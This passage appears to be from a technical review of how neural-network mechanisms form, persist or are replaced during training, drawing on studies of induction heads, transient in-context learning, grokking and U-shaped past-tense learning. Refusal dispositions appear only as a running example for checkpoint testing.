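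A later stage can also damage an ability, as happened in a second network with about 50,000 weights. It received pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and answer zero, the best guess without knowing the rule. By step 40,000 it could infer the rule from the examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at inferring the rule when the inputs were unusually large, a decline that tests on typical inputs alone would have missed. Over the same period, many of the weights that rescale its internal activity fell to zero, and the local learning coefficient dropped.

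### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. Bayesian inference spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Nearly all of the probability ends up in the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

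F = nL + λ log n

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss at the best point in the region, λ is the local learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm.

A weight's contribution to λ depends on how fast the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. If the loss rises as *w*² at a distance *w*, the values that keep the loss within ε of the minimum span a width proportional to ε^(1/2), and the weight adds ½ to λ. If the loss rises only as *w*⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and the weight adds ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. For independent weights, these contributions add up, so the volume of nearly optimal settings is proportional to ε^λ. A set of *n* examples is too small to reliably distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/*n*, so the volume of settings that fit about equally well shrinks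 as n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log *n*.

For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 60.

| Training examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Bayesian inference favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,453 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 27,359 | 27,359 | Neither |
| 200,000 | 100,122 | 98,732 | Complex |

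The complex solution lowers the loss term by 0.01*n* but raises the complexity term by 50 log *n*. The reduction grows faster than the increase and overtakes it near *n* = 54,500. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. Without the smaller terms in the full formula, the simple solution is more than 10^17 times as probable as the complex one at 50,000 examples, but the complex one is more than 10^21 times as probable as the simple one at 60,000.

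In grokking, the memorizing and general solutions both fit the training data, so λ alone decides between them, as in Cullen and colleagues' analysis.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to ordinary training. Gradient descent updates a single setting of the weights, which may never reach the favored region. The formula also depends on the number of examples, not training steps, so it doesn't predict when a network will switch. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. In that work, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent jumped between solutions, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the jumps. They regard the general connection between Bayesian inference and gradient descent as an open problem.

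Another difficulty is that the theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training usually isn't at one, although the estimates were stable in practice. The typical transition in the theory goes from a simple solution to a more complex one, but in the language model λ fell while previous-token heads were forming. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but no existing theory fully accounts for such stages.

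Even if the formula matched gradient descent perfectly, it would not show whether earlier structure survives, because it compares solutions only by their loss and complexity. A complex solution with a λ of 60 could include all of the simple solution's circuitry or none of it, so researchers have to examine the circuits themselves.

### What remains of the earliest predictions

Predicting the next token from the current one alone is a useful test case, because language models do this early in training and later use more context. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for what remains of this ability in models with up to a billion weights. At each checkpoint they froze the weights and trained a mask that set most of them to zero, so that the rest would predict like a table of bigram (adjacent token pair) frequencies. They did not mask the layers that convert tokens to and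 from internal activity.

In the fully trained Pythia 1B, an open language model, a subnetwork made up of 0.17% of the maskable weights had losses on individual tokens that correlated at 0.96 with those of the bigram table. The correlation for the full model was 0.63.

The subnetworks matched the table best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's own predictions had been closest to it. The mechanism therefore kept improving after the behavior had begun to fade from the output. With 500,000 weights, the correlation later fell slightly, from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that training had partly adapted these weights to more nuanced predictions.

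A search this flexible can find a subnetwork that the model doesn't use. It found bigram subnetworks even in networks with random weights, though they matched the table less well. The ablations are better evidence, because removing the subnetwork from a trained model severely damaged its predictions, even when the subnetwork contained less than 0.2% of the weights. So the model's later abilities depend on weights that can still produce its earliest ones.

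This does not mean the early behavior was dormant, because the researchers had to switch off almost the entire network to recover it, rather than make a small edit.

### Heads that acquire a new role

Some attention heads change their function during training. A function-vector head produces activity that represents the task in a prompt, such as naming a country's capital. To identify these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples to obscure the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

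One study followed induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had earlier been as good at copying as the specialized induction heads, and their copying scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

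Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why copying scores fall in some function-vector heads. Induction may be a stepping stone that the heads stop using once they have learned something more effective. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their copying scores fall only because their attention now serves several purposes. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that switching off function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially harms learning from examples. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never copied at all.

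Şahin and colleagues' model learned tasks from examples with little practice at copying, which is also evidence against a strict version of the stepping-stone idea. Induction may be a common starting point for function-vector heads but not a necessary one. Researchers could test this directly by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

The converted head largely stops copying, which is closer to overwriting. The network can still copy because other heads remain induction heads, so for the network as a whole this looks like building on earlier structure. A behavior that depended on the converted head alone would have had no other heads to support it.

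A head can also gain a new role and keep the old one. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on strings of facts such as "ab = c", meaning that a combined with b gives c. The letters stood for elements of groups, which are systems with an operation like addition on a clock. Their meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to work them out from the facts it saw. Across training runs, it acquired its skills in the same order:

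1. It predicted the equals signs and commas.
2. It learned which letters belong to the same group, and began to favor the two letters in the question as answers.
3. It copied the answer from an identical earlier fact, and then from a reversed one, such as "ba = c" for "ab".
4. It learned to recognize the identity element, which leaves others unchanged as zero does in addition, and to rule out answers that earlier facts excluded.
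5. It partly learned to chain several facts together.

Todd and colleagues suggest that the skills in the fourth step build on copying. The order in which skills appear is weak evidence for this on its own, because training may produce the most useful skills first. Copying an identical fact is enough to answer about 68% of the training questions, averaged over sequence lengths, while recognizing the identity adds only about 4%.

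The attention heads provide stronger evidence. One head did nearly all the copying. Transferring its activity from a sequence with a copyable answer to one without raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The copying head also helps with identity questions. If d is the identity, the answer to "dp" is p. Another head raises the logits of both d and p, and the copying head lowers the logit of d, which leaves p as the answer.

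In some groups the order of the letters matters, so a reversed fact can give the wrong answer. More than 97% of the time, the copying head still raised the logit of the letter it attended to, even when that letter was wrong. An early tendency can thus persist in a component after the network has learned better methods.

### Suppressing the early structure

Even if two abilities always develop in the same order, the later one may not need the earlier one. To test whether it does, researchers have to prevent the earlier one from developing, as *Sudden Drops in the Loss* did with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Around step 20,000 of ordinary training, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

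The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The comparison below shows the models after 100,000 steps. Guessing would give a grammar accuracy of 50%.

| Attention to related words | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
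| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the model's grammar never suddenly improved. This is good evidence that the later ability builds on the earlier structure, although the penalty may also have hindered other computations that use the same attention. The dependence is only partial, since the penalized model still scored well above chance. More of the structure was also not associated with better grammar, either in the rewarded model or across ordinary runs with different random starts.

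Under the penalty, the loss dropped sharply around step 6,000, apparently because the model had learned another useful strategy, one that competes with the grammatical attention. Lifting the penalty well before then made the grammatical attention form earlier and more strongly than usual. When the penalty was lifted long afterwards, the attention never showed its usual sharp rise. Lifting it while the model was learning the other strategy produced the worst models. The table shows a small advantage from a brief penalty, but this disappeared with longer training.

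An early strategy can therefore prevent a later one from forming. This resembles Hubinger's hypothetical network, in which learning one feature prevents the network from learning another. If the same is true of dispositions, the timing of an intervention could matter as much as its content, and a correction that works at one checkpoint may fail a few thousand steps later.

### The same algorithm in different heads

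The attention heads that produce an ability may change even while the ability stays constant. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The fully trained models do this in three steps: some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" and lowers the logit of "John".

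In the model with 160 million weights, one of the heads that copied the name took on this role after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that role near the end of training just as a different head gained it. Performance on the tasks held steady as heads changed roles.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring how much of each step's effect passed through the expected types of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Larger models also tended to keep the same components for longer.

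However, the researchers could not have found a different algorithm that the model used earlier and then abandoned, because they worked out the final algorithm at the end of training and looked for it only at checkpoints where all its parts already existed. They also tested the algorithm's stability on only this one task, which is simple enough that there may be few good ways to do it.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares the first heads to pass a test for induction with those that passed it at the end of training, in three models that use about a billion weights per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. An overlap of a third can mean that half of the early heads still passed at the end, since two sets of four heads that share two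 have an overlap of 2/6.

The same low overlap can also result from different histories. Pythia and OLMoE lost strong early heads and gained others. OLMo kept its original circuit, a single head, and its overlap was low only because more heads joined later. That head also kept its role through another abrupt change, when the share of OLMo's heads acting as attention sinks (heads that attend mostly to the first token of the text) rose from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints. This is a rare direct observation of a learned mechanism surviving a later transition, but it concerns one head in one training run.

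A head that no longer passes the induction test may still contribute to copying, so Xu also switched off heads that had lost the pattern. When the circuits first formed, switching off the heads that would later lose it cut accuracy on a copying test by about 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE. By the end of training, the effect depended on what the heads had become:

| Heads switched off at the end of training | What they now do | Change in copying accuracy |
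|---|---|---|
| Pythia's three former induction heads | Attend to the first token | +0.3 points |
| One former induction head in OLMoE | Attends to the first token | −0.3 points |
| Another former induction head in OLMoE | Finds the earlier occurrence of the current token | −3.1 points |
| An OLMoE head that was never an induction head | Finds the earlier occurrence of the current token | −3.2 points |

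The heads that became attention sinks had left the circuit, since removing them did no more harm than removing random heads from the same layers. The OLMoE head that now finds earlier occurrences was still part of the circuit but in a different position, since copying requires finding the earlier occurrence first. The last row supports this interpretation, because a head that had only ever found earlier occurrences mattered just as much. Only OLMoE showed such a move, and Xu had only one training run of each model.

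Xu concludes that the ability to copy is stable while the heads behind it change. The copying test is stronger evidence that the heads change than that the ability is stable. Accuracy was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training, but it must have been at least 10% when the circuits formed, because early ablations lowered it by that much. The test used random tokens, so copying in ordinary text may have declined less. Tigges and colleagues' steady task scores are better evidence that an ability can outlast its components.

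### Function, algorithm and component

Whether a later stage preserves or overwrites earlier structure depends on the level you look at: the function (what the network can do), the algorithm (the steps it follows), or the components (the heads and weights that carry out those steps).

| Example | Function | Algorithm | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the sentence with "Mary" | Kept | Kept, once formed | Some heads replaced |
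| Predicting from the current token alone | Gone from the output | Largely recoverable | Still in use, partly adapted |
| Inferring a rule from unusually large inputs | Weakened | Not known | Many scaling weights fell to zero |

This complicates the ablation test for a disposition. If a model still declines to forge a doctor's note after the heads originally responsible are switched off, it may have adopted a new algorithm, or it may be following the same steps with different heads. If the steps are the same, it should respond to unfamiliar requests much as before. To find out which happened, researchers would have to trace the steps again at the later checkpoint, as Tigges and colleagues did.

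Stable algorithms may also be less common for dispositions than for the tasks in these studies. A model has few good ways to work out that "Mary" should receive the drink, but many cues could lead it to decline the forged note.

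## Can the mechanism change while behavior on the training data stays the same?

Two mechanisms can give the same answers on every training example and different answers elsewhere. If training replaces one with the other, the network's accuracy on the training data stays the same, but its disposition changes. The best-studied cases are small transformers that first use information in the prompt to answer, then later use associations stored in their weights.

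### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight drawings with their labels, then one more drawing to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabeled drawing, so the network could find a match and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels, which is in-weights learning.

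The researchers measured in-context learning with prompts that labeled two characters 0 and 1 at random, so memorized labels didn't help. Accuracy on these prompts rose early in training and then declined, while accuracy on the training prompts was perfect and the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had used the same setup but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so it had looked permanent.

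Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline in in-context learning. Using more characters slowed the decline, and so did making some characters moderately more common than others. Natural language has many words with very uneven frequencies, which may be why nobody had reported the effect in large language models. Singh and colleagues warn that small models trained for very long could lose in-context learning without their developers noticing.

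### One query with its labels swapped

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline using a network small enough to analyze part by part. It had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Each prompt showed two labeled characters and then a new drawing of one of them. The training data contained 12,800 characters, each with 20 drawings and one fixed label.

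The researchers used four tests to find out how the network chose its answers:

| Test | What the prompt shows | What a high score requires |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | Two characters labeled 0 and 1 at random | Using the pairing in the prompt |
| Pure in-weights | Neither the character in question nor its label | Recalling the label unaided |
| Constrained in-weights | The right label, next to a different character | Recalling which label in the prompt belongs to the character |
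| Flip | Both characters, with their usual labels swapped | Using the pairing in the prompt instead of the memorized one |

On every test except the pure in-weights one, they compared only the two labels in the prompt, so guessing gives 50%.

After long training, the network scored 98.7% on the constrained test. On the pure in-weights test, it scored only 0.08% even in a much longer run, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. The network could pick out the right label when the prompt contained it, but it had not learned to recall the label unaided. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

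The flip test shows which strategy determines the answer. Suppose character X had the label 24 throughout training and character Y had 25. A flip prompt shows X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks about X. The in-context strategy gives 25, which counts as correct, and the constrained strategy gives 24. On a training prompt, where X appears with 24, both strategies give 24.

The flip score rose as in-context learning took over, fell back to 50% when the strategies were evenly balanced, and ended at 0. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network could use either strategy and the balance between them shifted.

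### A new first layer for the same second layer

The in-context strategy used the induction circuit, in which first-layer heads mark each label with the character before it and second-layer heads find the match. Later in training, the first-layer heads stopped attending from each label to the previous token and attended to the label itself instead.

Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer then turned each label into a representation of the character it usually goes with, though they couldn't verify this directly. If so, the second layer could keep doing the same job, which was to find the position that matched the query and copy its label. On the flip prompt, the two versions work as follows:

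| First-layer heads attend from each label to | Stored at label 25, which follows X | Stored at label 24, which follows Y | Answer for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous token | X | Y | 25 |
| The label itself | Y | X | 24 |

To test this explanation, the researchers combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, the test scores hardly changed after the initial flat stretch. A second layer that had ended up being used for the constrained strategy could therefore still support in-context learning. When they instead fixed the first layer and the embedding at a chosen checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the scores stayed flat from that point on, so the disposition had changed because the first layer changed.

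The second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from the end of the ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they also tried second layers from a network trained only on prompts that the constrained strategy could solve. Layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

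The two strategies thus shared the second layer while competing for the first, an arrangement the researchers call "coopetition" (cooperation between rivals). The constrained strategy did not in turn depend on in-context learning. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the constrained strategy developed much as usual.

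The order of training mattered too. If the constrained strategy had already fully formed, ordinary training prompts no longer produced in-context learning. This is an example of path dependence, although in ordinary training the strategy that came first later disappeared.

### Why the constrained strategy won

Both strategies get the training answers right, but their losses can differ because loss also depends on the network's confidence. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of a character, while the constrained strategy matches a drawing to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues suspected that this difference gave the constrained strategy a slight advantage, and built a toy model to see what effect such an advantage would have.

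With each part of the network reduced to a single number, the toy model's loss is

L = [(1 − *abc*)² + μ] × (1 − *dbc*)² + α*a*²*d*²

Here *a* is the strength of the first-layer part used for in-context learning, *d* is the strength of the part used by the constrained strategy, and *b* and *c* are the parts they share. The constant μ is the disadvantage of in-context learning, and α penalizes having both first-layer parts at once. With *b* and *c* at full strength and α at 0.1, the loss is:

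| First-layer parts | Loss if μ = 0.1 | Loss if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1 | 1 |
| In-context only (*a* = 1, *d* = 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constrained only (*a* = 0, *d* = 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the full model, the parts are lists of numbers, and *d* is a longer list that takes more time to learn. In-context learning therefore forms first and removes most of the loss. If μ is above zero, some loss remains, so *d* keeps growing and the penalty then pushes *a* back to zero. In-context learning stays if μ is zero, because it leaves no loss to reduce.

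The researchers used the model to find a way to make in-context learning last. They changed the training prompts so that one of the labeled drawings was identical to the query, which makes the match easy. The labels were still fixed, so the network could still have used the constrained strategy, but this time in-context learning persisted and the flip score approached 1. The same change also kept in-context learning from declining in a 12-layer network, though the network trained without the change had not fully lost it by the end of the run.

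In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues had found that a different remedy, a moderate penalty on large weights, seemed to stop the decline of in-context learning for as long as they trained, but it also left the network with little in-weights learning. This suggests that in-context learning needed smaller weights than memorizing the labels, and in that sense the decline is the reverse of grokking.

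In-context learning gave the right answer to every training prompt, yet a rival with a slightly lower loss still replaced it.

### Preserving an ability by forgetting words

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar change in language models trained on ordinary text. It used checkpoints from the MultiBERTs, which are BERT models that differ in their random starting points. A model can tell that "dog" is a noun either from its place in the sentence or from stored knowledge of the word. These two methods give the same answer in "The dog is happy" but different answers in "The happy is dog".

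At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify nouns and adjectives from the model's internal activity. On the switched sentences, its predictions increasingly depended on the word's identity instead of its position. The researchers also replaced the noun and the adjective with random embeddings, which carry no learned information. The probe's accuracy on these rose early in training and then fell to chance. The ability to use an unknown word's position, which they call structural in-context learning, also faded in Pythia 1.4B.

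This is evidence about natural language, but it is less direct than the flip test because a probe can extract information from a layer that the model may not use in its outputs.

Anand and colleagues tested a remedy on a small model trained on an artificial version of the task. They reset all of its word embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, a method called active forgetting. The model could no longer rely on stored knowledge of individual words, and it became nearly perfect at handling words with random embeddings. But it also could not keep useful knowledge about common words.

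Stopping the resets partway through training solved this problem. The model then memorized common words but still used the sentence to interpret rare and unknown ones, an ability the resets had produced. A short period of resets worked only some of the time. A penalty on large weights, the remedy from 2023, did not preserve structural in-context learning.

Anand and colleagues also adapted the method to an already trained language model, GPT-2 large. They trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings and restoring the original embeddings after each step. The model became much better at simple logical arguments about an unknown word, while ordinary further training left it poor at them.

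### When the later solution fits the training data better

In some experiments, the later mechanism gives more accurate answers on the training data, so the network loses an ability as its loss falls. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained networks to continue lists of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise. The rules for all the training lists came from a fixed set.

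In a simplified example, each training list pairs numbers with their products by a fixed multiplier, which is always 1, 2 or 5. A new list pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 8, and the network must give the number that goes with 3. A general solution works out the multiplier from the list and answers about 12. A memorizing solution uses whichever of the three training multipliers fits best, which is 5, and answers 15. The memorizing solution does better on the training lists, especially short ones, because it has fewer multipliers to choose from.

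With 16 to 128 training rules, the networks first improved on lists with new rules, then got worse as they moved to the memorizing solution. With 362 or more rules, they reached the general solution and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain this using the trade-off between loss and complexity in singular learning theory. The general solution comes first because it is simpler. Adding rules makes the memorizing solution more complex and reduces its advantage in accuracy, which delays the switch to memorizing. Their estimates of complexity mostly fitted this account. But the theory implies that every network should eventually memorize, and networks trained on many rules showed no sign of doing so.

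*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in three different tasks. Averaging the answers of the two solutions, weighted by how well each fits the data and how complex it is, predicted a network's outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The formula has three adjustable constants and does not use the network's weights. As the number of training tasks increased, the time before a network switched to memorizing grew more than proportionally.

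However, a general ability can fade without one circuit replacing another. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the regression task with kernel machines, which learn only how to combine a fixed set of features. As the amount of training data grows, a kernel machine learns simple parts of the memorizing solution before complicated ones. The simple parts happen to come close to the general solution, so the machine does well on new rules until it learns the rest of the memorizing solution.

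Turnbull and Simon's theory matched their experiments with up to 50,000 training examples, and they used it to calculate the outcome with far more. The theory also suggested a way to delay memorization in transformers by changing the statistical pattern of the training rules without changing their number. Their result concerns the amount of data, not the length of training, but it shows that fading alone is weak evidence of a change in mechanism. The evidence from Singh and colleagues' two-layer network is stronger because they swapped its layers and saw which one changed the answers.

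### Grammar rules that agree on every training sentence

Two rules can also fit the training data equally well in grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a network can front either the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule, and the correct one in English). Both rules produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

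The rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" None of the training questions are formed from sentences of this kind, so researchers can use such sentences to test which rule a model has learned.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that networks can adopt the hierarchical rule long after they have mastered the familiar sentences. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar questions was below 40% at the point where earlier researchers had stopped training, and it rose to nearly 90% with much longer training. Networks of medium depth switched to the hierarchical rule most often, and their internal computations were the most tree-like. But even networks that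 never switched developed tree-like structure close to the correct grammar, so that structure alone was not enough to produce the switch.

The mechanism can also change back and forth during training. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 networks on each of several datasets and tested them every 2,000 steps. Every network reached 100% accuracy on familiar questions and had a stable training loss, but some networks' accuracy on unfamiliar questions swung up and down throughout training. The networks whose accuracy settled ended at either 0% or 100%, which means they had adopted one rule completely.

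The outcome depended heavily on a side task in which the networks repeated sentences. When those sentences included clauses that interrupt the main one, like "who doesn't sing", most networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions. Without such clauses, none of the 50 networks learned it. Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the swings more common. The number of sentence structures in the side task also mattered. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized the patterns they had seen. With 5 to 20 they were often unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably adopted a rule.

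If dispositions behave the same way, data unrelated to a disposition could determine which rule produces it. A developer might leave every refusal example unchanged, add material on another subject, and still get a model that refuses different requests. But Qin and colleagues inferred the rules from the networks' answers and did not trace the circuits that produced them.

### Finding inputs that separate the mechanisms

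Models can use different mechanisms and still score almost the same on a held-out test set that resembles the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The worst copies apparently judged a sentence to be implied whenever it used the same words as the first.

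These are differences between finished networks, not changes within one network. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the copies that used word order and those that ignored it in separate basins of the loss landscape. This does not rule out a switch between mechanisms in other networks, since the accuracy of Qin and colleagues' unstable networks swung back and forth.

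When two mechanisms both fit the training data, training accuracy can't show which one a network is using, and a useful disposition can disappear even as the training loss falls. Developers therefore need to test the network on inputs for which the mechanisms produce different outputs, and repeat the test at many checkpoints, because a network may switch more than once.

Knowing which mechanisms to compare is harder. In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested for in-context learning and for pure in-weights learning. Scores on the in-weights test rose only slowly, so it revealed little about what had replaced in-context learning. The constrained strategy became clear only with a test designed for it.

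Larger language models pose the same difficulty. They learn tasks from examples mainly through function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found that they rely more on induction heads when using a longer text to predict the next token. A developer who tracked only one of these abilities could miss a change in the other.

Suppose that every training prompt for the model that declines to forge doctor's notes includes the instruction "Do not write medical documents". The model might decline because it follows the instruction, or because it has memorized that such requests get a refusal. Both mechanisms produce the same refusals in training. Developers could distinguish them with a prompt from a clinic that allows its doctors to draft notes for their own patients. A model that follows the prompt's instructions would write the note, while one that relies on memorized refusals would still decline.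 If the answer changed between two checkpoints, the developers would know that the disposition had changed, even if the model still refused every training prompt.

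## What does U-shaped learning show about lost and recovered behavior?

Psychologists call learning U-shaped when a learner gets something right, then gets it wrong for a while, then gets it right again. The standard example is the English past tense, where a young child says "went", later starts saying "goed", and eventually goes back to "went". The mistake is a side effect of progress, because the child has learned to add "-ed" to verbs and applies the rule too widely. If dispositions in neural networks followed the same course, some that disappear during a reorganization would come back.

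Children seem to learn a general rule for the past tense. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) notes that all English-learning children can form the past tense of new verbs by age three. In a 1958 experiment, only 1 of 86 children gave "glang" as the past tense of the invented verb "gling", even though "sing" becomes "sang" and "ring" becomes "rang".

### How often do children say "goed"?

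In 1992, Gary Marcus and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the everyday speech of 83 children. The median rate of errors such as "goed" was 2.5%, and it stayed roughly constant from age two into the school years. This low rate conflicts with the textbook account, in which "goed" replaces "went" for a time. But the children did use correct forms for a long period before their first error, as that account says. The errors began at about the time when children started to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably. Michael Maratsos objected in 2000 that common verbs dominate such averages, which can hide much higher error rates for rare verbs.

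Marcus and colleagues explained the errors by two separate processes, memory for irregular forms and a rule for regular ones. When memory supplies "went", it blocks the rule, and when memory fails, the child says "goed". The more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their children got it wrong, which fits this account. If it is right, the child never loses "went" but sometimes fails to retrieve it.

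### The network that started the debate

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that produced a U-shaped curve without separate mechanisms for rules and memory. For the input, they broke the sound of a verb's stem into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Cat", for example, becomes the start of the word plus "ca", then "cat", then "at" plus the end of the word. They described each group by features such as whether a sound is a vowel. A single layer of weights connected 460 input units to 460 output units, which represented the past tense in the same way.

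Training began with 10 very common verbs, 8 of them irregular. After 10 passes, the network had learned most of them. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. The addition abruptly cut the share of irregular verbs from 80% to 20%. Because all verbs used the same weights, the many new examples of "-ed" also changed the output for the old irregular verbs. Performance on irregular verbs dropped immediately, with many errors like "goed", and then gradually recovered.

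Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued in 1988 that the dip came from this sudden change in the vocabulary. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) recounts evidence suggesting that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant, and that children's early vocabulary has no surplus of irregulars. Pinker and Prince also estimated that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of verbs. Some of its errors, such as "ated", were of a kind that children rarely make.

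Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman replied with networks that had an extra layer and learned an artificial language with English-like verb patterns. In 1991 they kept the vocabulary fixed and still found dips in performance, but at different times for different verbs. They called this a micro U-shape, as opposed to a macro U-shape, which affects all irregular verbs together. In 1993 they enlarged the vocabulary gradually. The network first learned each verb by rote, then reorganized and began to treat verbs systematically once the vocabulary passed a critical size. Marcus objected in 1995 that even in the 1993 study, the errors appeared only after an abrupt change in the training procedure.

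The 1993 result resembles the switch from memorizing to a general algorithm in grokking. A grokked network can drop its memorized sums because the algorithm gives the same answers, but a network that learns the "-ed" rule still needs a way to produce exceptions such as "went".

### Modern networks on a fixed list of verbs

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the question with an encoder-decoder network, a machine translation design that reads a word sound by sound and then produces another word. They used about 4,000 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained on 80% of the list. The list stayed the same for all 100 passes, so any dip in accuracy had to come from learning itself.

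Kirov and Cotterell found no clear macro U-shape, but their network alternated between wrong and correct past tenses for some individual verbs. For "cling", it produced "clinged" at pass 5, "clung" at 11, "clinged" at 14, "clung" at 18, "clinged" at 21 and "clung" again at 28. It also alternated between "misleaded" and "misled" before settling on "misled". By the end, the network was right on more than 97% of the irregular verbs in its training data. The oscillations were not consistent across all irregular verbs, and Kirov and Cotterell did not claim that the network learns as children do.

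Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network many times from different random starting weights. Every copy became nearly perfect on the verbs it was trained on, but the copies differed widely in how well their answers for invented verbs, such as "scride", matched those of human volunteers. For regular forms, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56, and the figures Kirov and Cotterell had reported were at the high end. An older rule-based model fitted the human data better on most measures.

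Corkery and colleagues' training results help explain why a macro U-shape is hard to find, although they did not test for U-shaped learning. After 10 passes through the training data, their networks got only 6.5% of irregular verbs right. The networks learned regular verbs first and had no early period of correct irregulars to lose. Each verb appeared once per pass, so the networks saw "went" no more often than the past tense of a rare verb. Children hear "went" constantly, so they can start learning it before they learn the rule.

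### Dips in language models

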